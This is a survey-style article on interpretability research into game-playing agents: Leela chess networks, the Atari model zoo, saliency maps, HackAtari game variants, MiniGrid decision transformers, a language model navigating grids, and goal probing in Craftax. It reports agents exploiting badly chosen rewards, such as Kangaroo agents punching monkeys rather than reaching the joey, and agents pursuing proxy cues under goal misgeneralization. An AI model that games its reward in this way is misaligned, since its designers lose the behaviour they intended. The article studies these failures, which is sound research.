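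Three chess players, with ratings from over 1000 to over 2100, also scored how consistent each feature's active squares looked, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's original neurons, so the replacements are much easier for people to interpret.

### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. A queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%.

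The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the mate's probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the contribution rather than just removing it, so it probably overstates how much the mate depends on these features.

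The mate also works because a knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. One feature marks the squares that the rook covers, and it was active on g7 but not h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. This is good evidence that BT4 takes account of which squares the rook covers, because the researchers could predict the effect from the feature's label.

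Neither feature explains why BT4 ranks another move first. Surprisingly, White's pawn on g2 affects the ranking, though it has no part in the mate. Taking the pawn off the board raised the mate's probability to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. On their account, the pawn makes the queen on h3 appear protected and the king's position appear stable, so the network is less likely to act at once. Their follow-up tests support this only weakly. Suppressing a later feature related to the queen's protection raised the mate's probability by just 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature. A test of the supposed threat to the king changed the pawn capture's probability by about 3 points. The pawn clearly causes the mistake, but how it leads to the move is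 mostly unexplained.

### Testing one cause or tracing them all

A test such as patching the third move's square can reveal only the influence it was designed to find. A researcher looking for a mate on h7 would probably not think to test the g2 pawn, but a pathway includes any feature with a large enough effect. In another position, Lin and colleagues found that BT4 favored a queen check partly because of features marking the opponent's mate threat, which the check also stopped. A test of look-ahead alone would have missed this defensive reason.

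Tracing pathways can also confirm a mechanism already found by another method. In a position with the same combination as the knight puzzle described earlier, features for a rook attack on h4 contribute to the knight move to g6, and attention features carry their information from h4 to g6. This kind of look-ahead therefore also occurs outside T82.

The group also compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. With 100 features per pathway, the average overlap was 7.05% of the features that appeared in either one, or about 13 shared features. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some separation is expected, though, because the policy head scores each move from its own two squares. The result also doesn't show that BT4 compares the moves' consequences, which would be needed to claim that it searches.

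The disadvantage of tracing everything is that each pathway explains one move in one position, and people have to interpret it. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same narrow tests on thousands of puzzles, so they can say how often look-ahead was present and how often steering worked. Lin and colleagues have no comparable figure for how often BT4 misses a win because it overvalues defence.

Both studies explain why finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its move, which depends on everything that raises or lowers each candidate's score. In the queen puzzle, removing the L12H12 connection cuts the probability of the capture, the right move, from 5.8% to 1.0%. The connection therefore multiplies the capture's odds by about six, but even with it intact, the capture is far less likely than the retreat (37.0%). Measuring only the look-ahead would show a strong effect in favour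 of a move that T82 doesn't make.

Researchers could combine the two methods to find out how the override works. They would train a transcoder on T82's final feed-forward part and look for features that lower the solution's score in forgotten puzzles. If a few features do this across thousands of puzzles, removing them should restore the solutions with fewer side effects than steering all 64 squares. If the features differ from puzzle to puzzle, "a preference for safe play" may be a convenient name for many separate mechanisms. T82's weights and both groups' code are public, so the main work would be training the transcoder.

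## The Atari model zoo: many trained agents, few tests of goals

The Leela studies examined a few networks for one game in great detail. The Atari model zoo contains roughly a thousand agents, trained with several learning algorithms on 55 games. It was meant to make trained agents easier to understand, but researchers studying what goals Atari agents pursue mostly had to use other networks and change the games.

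### What the zoo contains

The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that lets programs play more than 50 games written for the Atari 2600 console. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, describe agents from seven algorithms, with at least three training runs per game:

| Family | Algorithms | How the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | A2C, IMPALA | Makes actions that led to more reward than expected more probable |
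| Value-based | DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X | Estimates the future reward from each action and usually takes the best |
| Evolutionary | ES, Deep GA | Tries random changes to the weights and favours those that score well |

Nearly everything else stays the same. Each agent receives the last four frames of the game in greyscale, shrunk to 84×84 pixels. Most of its network consists of three convolutional layers and one further layer.

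The DQN and Rainbow agents came from Dopamine, an earlier Google release. *Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research* offers training data for four agents on 60 games, but the zoo took only the final DQN and Rainbow networks. For the algorithms that Such and colleagues ran themselves, the zoo also has intermediate checkpoints, saved before training, after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours, after 400 million and 1 billion frames, and at human-level performance if the agent reached it. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compare agents that play equally well, so that differences between them aren't just differences in skill.

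It is unclear whether the IMPALA agents were released. The paper includes them, but Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019) names IMPALA among the algorithms the group hoped to add, and the project's documentation lists four self-trained algorithms instead of five.

The zoo also stores 2,500 steps of play for each network, including the frames, the console's memory and the network's activations, so people can analyse an agent without running it. The accompanying software makes videos of the activations during play, finds the image patches that most activate a given neuron, and generates artificial images that activate it even more.

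### What its makers found

Such and colleagues began with the first layer, whose weights are easy to interpret because they apply directly to the image. In networks trained by A2C and the value-based algorithms, some filters resembled edge detectors, and the weights were larger for the latest frame than for older ones. The evolutionary networks had less regular filters, and their weights were not larger for the latest frame.

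This difference did not carry over to behaviour in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and must surface for oxygen. All three runs of A2C and the evolutionary algorithms ES and Deep GA dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out. The value-based agents learned better strategies, even though their filters resembled A2C's.

To compare playing styles more systematically, the group trained image classifiers to identify from a single frame which algorithm had trained the agent. Across 13 games, the average F1 score ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five games. In Seaquest it was 0.88, and the classifier mostly confused A2C, ES and Deep GA with one another. But the test set was a fifth of the frames and came from the same networks as the training set, so the classifiers may partly have recognised individual runs.

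The best-known finding is a neuron in an Ape-X agent that follows the player's submarine in Seaquest. Such and colleagues noticed it in a video of the activations. The image patches that activated it most contained the submarine, and the artificial image that activated it most was full of submarine-like blobs. This is good evidence that the neuron detects the submarine, but an agent needs to know where its submarine is whatever its goal. They do not report testing how changing the neuron affects the agent's play.

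### Old software and newer agents

Uber's *Atari Zoo* is now hard to use. According to its documentation, it requires a version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow below 2.0, which means setting up software from 2019 or earlier. The networks are stored separately from the code, and by 2022 it was unclear whether people could still download them.

Newer collections have largely replaced the Atari model zoo. The security company Bitdefender released more than 25,000 agents for 60 games, though many are checkpoints from the same training runs. CleanRL, an open-source project, offers another set. Farama Foundation's *Atari* dataset contains ten episodes of these agents playing each of 57 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used several agents from these two collections and none from the zoo.

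### Why the zoo suited visualisation better than tests of goals

In its announcement, Uber asked whether an agent does what its designers intend or has found a loophole in the reward. The zoo could help answer this by showing whether a behaviour recurs across algorithms, games and seeds. Three runs would reveal a common habit, but not the rare preferences that appeared among hundreds of maze agents. Testing for goals also requires the equivalent of levels that distinguish one possible goal from another, and the zoo had no tools for making them.

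Atari games have no public source code, and Such and colleagues noted that changing how the games work would have meant learning to program in the console's assembly language. They left the games unchanged and added noise to the images instead. This can show how fragile an agent is, but not which of two targets it prefers.

The reward was also just the game's score, which seldom separates two possible targets in an unaltered game.

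Plans were no easier to study. In Sokoban and chess, researchers could use known solutions or best lines of play to decide which future moves to look for in a network. Most Atari games have no known best sequence of moves, and an agent can score well in many of them by reacting quickly. Researchers also had to work out which objects were on the screen from the pixels before they could label anything. Visualisation was easier because it needed only images and weights, which the zoo supplied.

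### Testing explanations based on saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small region, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. If blurring the ball lowers the network's score for the action "left" from 2.0 to 0.5, and blurring a brick lowers it only to 1.9, the ball will be bright on the map and the brick dim.

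*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims explained what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three such explanations on A2C agents they had trained themselves. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

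In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks. A popular explanation of good play is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap through which the ball can get behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If this was because the agent recognises tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that the agent does so, because the researchers didn't measure where it sent the ball.

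Amidar is a maze game in which enemies chase the player. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, although the score has no effect on the game. When Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers or kept resetting it to zero, the agent earned less reward, so the display did influence its play. But the map looked much the same whichever way they changed the score, and the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The map therefore gave almost no indication of how the agent used the score.

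They had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when close to the player, which suggested that the agent watches for nearby threats, but they had mostly imagined this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. Moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. The attribution work on CoinRun had the same limit, and researchers tested its labels by editing the network.

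### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

Saliency maps were more misleading in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent tracked the ball and tried to get it past its opponent.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*) found a different explanation by training an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent uses a decision tree to choose its moves from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

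The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their readable agent and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. The readable agent could play both versions after they removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it.

The ordinary agents might have failed against an invisible opponent just because the picture was unfamiliar. A fairer test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made this version without the game's source code by changing the console's memory during play. The game stores the opponent's position in two places and keeps overwriting one of them, so the edit works only in the other.

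A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 when the opponent stood still. Agents trained on the altered version averaged 18.1, so that version isn't inherently harder.

The HackAtari paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent may only be relying on a bad cue. It could be trying to hit the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball will be. It would then have the intended goal but a false belief about the ball, much as editing the cheese channels gave the maze agent a false belief about the cheese. The final scores can't distinguish this explanation from a goal of matching the opponent's height.

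### Easier games, lower scores

HackAtari now offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues used it to compare agents with people on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and one variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

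The agents usually did much worse. The table shows typical scores before and after a change for three algorithms, including M-DQN, a variant of DQN:

| Game and change | PPO | M-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0.4 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 303 → 76 |
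| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 63,181 → 190,569 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. High scores in training don't guarantee competence in slightly different games, but the failures have several possible causes. The Breakout agents depended on how bright the paddle and ball looked, which is weak evidence about their goals. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, stopped cars may have been unlike anything the agents had seen. IMPALA coped with the stopped cars and with the altered Pong, so agents trained on the original games don't inevitably fail these tests.

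Kangaroo comes closest to a test of goals. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. This is a badly chosen reward rather than goal misgeneralization, since training rewarded the punching. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored almost nothing, though one might expect an agent that also valued the joey to climb to it.

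Their scores of zero don't show that monkeys are their only goal. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained from the start without monkeys or coconuts also scored zero, while people averaged 12,200. Those agents can't have learned a shortcut involving monkeys. They probably never reached the joey, where the distant reward is, and so had no chance to learn to seek it. The readable agent from the Pong study did complete the level after its designers added a reward for getting closer to the joey.

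### What IRIS and DIAMOND represent

More recent work has looked inside Atari world models, which are networks that learn to predict what the game will show next. An agent can train on these predictions and need less real play. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

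Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames from each game and measured their accuracy with R². A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. These are the best results for Breakout:

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
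| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

Probes can read the paddle's position as easily from the image as from the models, so only the ball's position shows that the models add anything beyond the image. The probes did better in Pong, scoring about 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

The comparison with raw pixels probably exaggerates the models' contribution. The pixel probe does worse than guessing the average, so it has most likely overfitted, and a better-designed baseline might also recover the ball's position from pixels. Most of what the probe reads in IRIS is available before the transformer. The horizontal score is 0.83 in the part that turns the image into tokens, and the transformer raises it only to 0.85.

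To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted the activations in one transformer layer along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Shifting along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as shifting along the ball's.

Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but pushing a network's activations harder in almost any direction tends to change its output more. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether the push moved the predicted ball in the expected direction, which is the kind of result that made the Sokoban edits convincing. The paper doesn't specify which released weights it used, if any, so other researchers can't be sure of repeating these tests on the same networks.

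Even a successful edit would test only the simulator. It could show that IRIS keeps track of the ball, but an agent trained inside IRIS might still follow its opponent's paddle.

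## MiniGrid: simple worlds in which researchers train their own agents

Atari games made poor tests of goals because researchers couldn't easily change them. MiniGrid's designers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, made it easy to change, mainly so that graduate students could adapt it.

A MiniGrid level is a grid of squares, each of which is empty or holds one object, such as a wall, a key, a door or a ball. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick things up, drop them, open doors, or signal that it is done. By default it sees only part of the grid, typically the 7×7 block of squares in front of it, and is also given the direction it faces and a short written mission. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes some standard tasks, including Empty, in which the agent crosses a bare room to a green square, and DoorKey, in which it must first find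 a key and unlock a door.

The reward is zero unless the agent completes the mission, in which case it is:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

With 100 steps allowed, a 12-step solution earns 0.892 and a 20-step solution earns 0.82, so a detour costs little compared with failing.

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build a walled room with a goal and a randomly placed agent in four short commands. To run the lamp-and-pad test, a researcher could put a ball and a green square in different rooms with a few lines of Python, whereas moving the coin in CoinRun meant editing C++ source code.

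The Farama Foundation maintains MiniGrid. According to the foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), a version from May 2026 added support for Python 3.13 and 3.14. An older project page, *Minimalistic gridworld reinforcement learning environments*, reports that MiniGrid is fairly fast, at up to 5,000 frames per second on a laptop. For larger-scale training, EnvPool's *Minigrid* runs many copies in parallel. It covers all 81 tasks in MiniGrid 3.0.0 and the 96 tasks in BabyAI, an extension with written instructions.

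MiniGrid doesn't come with a standard set of trained agents. The Farama Foundation points users to example training code with settings known to work, and the package includes a scripted bot that solves the BabyAI tasks. Researchers who want to study a network have to train one or get one from elsewhere, so different groups seldom study the same network.

### An agent that aims for a requested score

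In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom trained small decision transformers on MiniGrid and traced how they choose moves. A decision transformer is a network that learns from recordings of play. Each recorded step includes the observation, the action and the reward that the player went on to collect (the "reward-to-go"). The network learns to predict the action from the observation, the reward-to-go and, in most versions, earlier steps.

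After training, the user chooses the reward-to-go. If the user requests 0.9, the network picks actions that tended to accompany a return of 0.9 in the recordings. If the user requests −1, it acts like a player who failed.

Bloom used the Dynamic Obstacles task, in which the agent has to reach a green square while balls move around at random. Hitting a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. The recordings came from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent during its training, so they included both failures and successes. The network that Bloom analysed has one layer and two attention heads, and receives only the requested return and the current view. Its behaviour depended on the request:

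| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Doesn't avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

It was less accurate between these values. When given a target of 0.3, for example, it tended to score about 0.8, as Bloom acknowledged in reply to a reader.

### From the square ahead to the move

Bloom removed several non-linear steps from the network so that the contributions of its parts to each action's score could be added up. The analysis mostly used the score for "forward" minus the score for "right".

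MiniGrid describes each square with code numbers for its object and colour. Bloom fed these to the network as ordinary quantities, so an obstacle (6) looked like three quarters of a goal (8). For the square directly ahead, the most direct route from input to output contributes:

0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
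| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This route steers the agent away from walls and towards the green square, but hardly distinguishes an obstacle from empty floor. One attention head makes most of that distinction. It divides its attention between the requested return and the view, and shifts towards the view when anything other than empty floor is ahead. A high object code in the view then lowers the score for "forward". Attention to the requested return raises that score, so attending less to it lowers the score further.

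To check this, Bloom replaced the head's output with its average while the agent faced an obstacle and the requested return was 0.9. The probability of stepping forward rose from about 0 to 0.9. With a requested return of −1, the other head kept the agent off the green goal square when the agent approached from above, and the feed-forward part did so when the agent approached from the left. The network therefore seems to have learned separate habits for avoiding the goal from different directions, rather than one general rule.

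Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. Each ablation example is a single position. The green square was also always in the same corner, so the network could recognise its surroundings in many ways. The number codes affected what the network learned too, and early versions avoided the green square as well as the obstacles. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the final steps of episodes, but thought a better encoding would have made the fix unnecessary.

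### A remembered instruction

Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, has three layers and a memory of recent steps. In its task, the agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The agent normally sees the first object only at the start. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a Gridworld Agent*, Bloom's account of the project, links to the trained model and its training record.

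Bloom also released the training code and an interactive app. The *Decision Transformer Interpretability* documentation explains how to run both. In the app, a person plays the game while watching the network's activations and the actions it would choose. The player can put the network in positions it would never reach by itself, which is useful because it otherwise follows almost the same route every time.

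Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in the network's representation of its observations that separates "the first object was a key" from "the first object was a ball". To test it, they added two decoys to the first observation (balls if the agent had started beside a key), at positions where the agent might see the first object from elsewhere in the level. In most cases, the decoys shifted the network's preference between left and right 80–90% as much as swapping the real object did. Changing the direction itself had similar effects, and the decoys also worked on a second network trained on the same recordings. But in one arrangement of the objects, with a high requested return, reversing the direction didn't reverse the turn.

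These edits can redirect the agent from one real object to another, so they come closer to switching a goal than moving the cheese signal in the Procgen maze network did. But the direction records what the agent saw at the start, so the edit most likely gives the agent a false memory and leaves the rule "go to the matching object" unchanged. Bloom and Bailey left for later work which parts of the network use this memory and how the requested return changes what it does.

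### Whose goal does an imitator have?

A decision transformer is awkward to use for studying goals because the same weights can produce an agent that seeks the green square or one that avoids it, depending on the return the user requests.

The behaviour of Bloom's network doesn't fit well with the idea that its real goal is to earn the requested return. An agent trying to earn −1 in Dynamic Obstacles could walk into the nearest wall, yet the network avoids walls. An agent trying to earn 0.3 could wait before entering the green square. The network's failure to do either makes sense if it reproduces what players with similar returns usually did, provided that the recorded players mostly failed by hitting obstacles.

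Tests for proxy goals are also hard to interpret. Two thirds of MemoryDT's training recordings came from an agent whose moves Bloom had made much more random. If MemoryDT goes to the wrong object in a new level, it might be pursuing a proxy goal, or something unfamiliar might have made it imitate the more random agent. Bloom noticed that pushing the network off its usual route seemed to trigger this imitation.

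For this reason, Bloom calls MemoryDT an "agent simulator", not an agent. Bloom argues that it is worth studying because researchers know the goals of the agents it imitates and can look for how MemoryDT represents those goals. This is reasonable, but it can't establish that the network itself has any of them.

### A language model in the grid

A language model has the same ambiguity, since it learned by predicting text and gets its task from a prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without training it on the task. They used MiniGrid but converted each level to text, showed the model the whole grid and let it move up, down, left or right.

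They made 300 grids, from 7×7 to 15×15, and ran the model ten times on each. A standard search algorithm told them which moves lay on a shortest path. The share of such moves fell as they added walls, from fully open grids (0) to mazes without loops (1):

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

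Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The model reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt may also have caused this behaviour, because it included a long explanation that the model must collect the key before opening a door.

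### A map, a plan and the effect of reasoning

The model writes out some reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations just before and just after this reasoning.

To recover a map, the researchers gave a probe the coordinates of a square and trained it to predict the square's contents. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. But the whole map is in the prompt, and the researchers report no baseline probe trained on the prompt or on a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the map the probe itself computed.

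They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the decoded map explains the model's moves less well overall than the real grid does. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one, so the model probably had better information than the probe recovered.

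Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Reasoning made the next move easier to read but the map and longer plans harder:

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly more often before reasoning, at 7.3%. Paths often continue in a straight line, so random guessing, at about 0.1%, is too easy a baseline. The drop in map accuracy doesn't show that the model has lost the map, since it can still access it in the prompt.

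The evidence that the model uses these representations is weak. The researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. This is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer, so it doesn't show where the model plans.

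### When a reflex and a plan choose the same move

MiniGrid's main advantage for studying plans is that researchers control every square and can calculate the shortest path exactly. Its main weakness is that many levels are so simple that an agent can follow the shortest path without planning. Consider a reflex that always steps to the open square nearest the goal. In these two layouts, A is the agent, G is the goal and # is a wall:

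```
  Same move        Different moves

  #########        #########
  #.......#        #.......#
  #.#####.#        #.#####.#
  #..A...G#        #..A..#G#
  #########        #########
```

In the left panel, the reflex and a planner both take four steps to the right. In the right panel, an extra wall blocks the corridor, so the shortest path takes 12 steps and starts with a move to the left. The reflex still goes right until it reaches the dead end, then keeps stepping back and going right again without end.

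A network that goes left in the second layout may have planned, or it may only have learned to turn away from blocked corridors. To tell which, researchers would have to test many layouts in which the dead end is further away or has a different shape, then look for the route inside the network and edit it, as others did in Sokoban.

The whole grid should also be visible. With MiniGrid's usual partial view, an agent facing right couldn't see the opening behind it, so it might make a wrong move for lack of information rather than lack of a plan. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding unexplored squares, but went back to showing the whole grid after GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both kept retracing their steps and walking towards known dead ends.

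Their perfect score on open grids isn't evidence of planning, because every step towards the goal is optimal there. Mazes are more informative, but even there a reflex to step towards the goal will often pick the right move. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often. Measuring this would take a few lines of code and would show how much of the model's 66.6% in mazes the reflex could match.

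## Craftax: looking for goals and foresight in an open-ended game

In many MiniGrid levels, an agent would make the same move whether it planned or simply reacted. Craftax is a much richer game where an agent has to find food and water, fight monsters, and make tools that let it make better tools. Some rewards take hundreds of steps of preparation, so a network could benefit from representing its current goal or looking ahead. Three studies have looked for signs of either, with mixed results.

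### The game and its release

Craftax is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft that Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Each episode takes place in a new world, and the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and the agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each one in an episode. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. It needs wood, coal and iron to make that pickaxe, with a table and a furnace nearby, and it can't mine the iron without a stone pickaxe.

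*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) released two environments. Craftax-Classic copies Crafter closely but runs about 250 times as fast. The full game, Craftax, adds dungeons, spells, and potions whose effects change from one episode to the next.

| | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| World | One 64×64 map | Nine floors |
| Achievements | 22 | 65 |
| Kinds of creature | 3 | 19 |
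| Actions | 17 | 43 |

The game and the training both run on the graphics card, so an agent can train for a billion steps in about an hour on a single card. A person playing five steps a second would need more than six years to play that many. In Craftax-Classic, an ordinary agent reached about 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes. But in the full game, the best agent on the scoreboard in PyPI's *Craftax*, the project's package page, earns 19.5% of the maximum after a billion steps.

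The release also includes code for training baseline agents and a small set of recorded human games, only one of which reaches the end. The package page lists no trained agents. Another project, Hugging Face's *ReMDM Planner*, offers agents with memory, trained for a billion steps on each game, but the three groups discussed below all trained their own agents.

The developers are still fixing bugs in Craftax. Version 1.7.0, dated October 27, 2026 on pepy.tech's download statistics page *craftax*, fixed a bug that could make off-screen creatures appear in the agent's observations. All three studies predate the fix, and an earlier bug had a much larger effect on one of them.

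### Observations made of symbols

Craftax can show the agent an image or a list of numbers, called a symbolic observation. Researchers usually choose the list because the game runs about ten times as fast with it. For each visible square, the list has a 1 for each thing that is present and a 0 for each thing that could be there but isn't. The inventory, health and other measurements follow. The list has 1,345 numbers in Craftax-Classic and 8,268 in the full game.

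This format is easy to edit. To replace a diamond with stone, a researcher sets the square's "diamond" number to 0 and its "stone" number to 1. The edited observation is identical to what the game would produce if stone were there, whereas an edited image might contain details that did not appear in the network's training data.

The same format makes baseline probes very strong. A linear probe on the raw observation can read "iron in view" and "stone pickaxe in the inventory" directly, without recognising them in an image. This makes the comparison fair, because a probe on the network's activations gains no advantage from object recognition alone. But it also makes the baseline hard to beat, especially when the visible objects and the inventory largely determine what the agent will do next.

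### Probing and steering a Craftax agent

Thomas Bush, who led the Sokoban study in which edits to a plan redirected the agent, ran into this problem when looking for goals in Craftax. The project, described in *Searching for Goals*, was inspired by "retargeting the search", a proposal to find the part of an AI system that specifies its goal and replace the contents with a chosen goal.

Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps on the full game. The transformer receives stored past observations along with the current one, so it has some memory. Bush followed an existing training recipe, *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, whose agent had beaten the original Craftax baselines.

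Bush first trained linear probes to predict which of several goals and subgoals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals, although similar edits had moved the apparent target in mazes.

Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probe results are weak evidence for this conclusion, because an agent with a stone pickaxe beside iron will almost certainly mine the iron, whether or not it represents doing so as a goal.

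A more sensitive test would use only moments when the observation doesn't reveal the agent's goal. For example, an agent crossing empty grassland might be heading for either a lake or a cave that it saw earlier. Its activations could encode the destination even though nothing in view indicates it. If probes did no better than the baseline at such moments, the case against a represented goal would be much stronger.

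The steering failure is separate evidence, but it depends on the same probes. If the probes learned to detect the agent's surroundings and inventory, steering with their vectors would give the agent conflicting information about the world without changing its goal. The agent might also represent its goals non-linearly, or divide the game into different goals than Bush did. The experiments therefore make it less likely that the agent has a simple linear representation of these particular goals that researchers can find and edit this way.

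Researchers could check the steering method on an agent that is known to use a goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes Craftax agents that receive a goal as part of their input. They succeed 98% of the time when the goal is a wooden pickaxe, 87% for a stone one and never for an iron one. Probing for the goal would be trivial, since it is in the input. If vectors from those probes also failed to redirect the agent, Bush's steering failure would be weak evidence about whether an ordinary agent has goals.

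### Transplanting weights

Bush then tried to change the agent's behaviour through its weights:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as points only for killing cows. Penalise changes to the weights, so that most of them stay close to their old values.
2. Find the weights that changed most, and copy only those into the original agent.
3. Measure how much of the new reward the altered agent earns over 1,000 episodes.

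Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the fully retrained copy. In Bush's examples, copying 50,000 weights produced agents that hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water.

This changes what the agent pursues, and Bush didn't have to give it false information about where anything was. The result shows that a small change to the weights is enough to redirect the agent, but not that the original agent stored its goals in the weights that changed. Further training can teach a network something new, and the penalty favored doing so by changing few weights.

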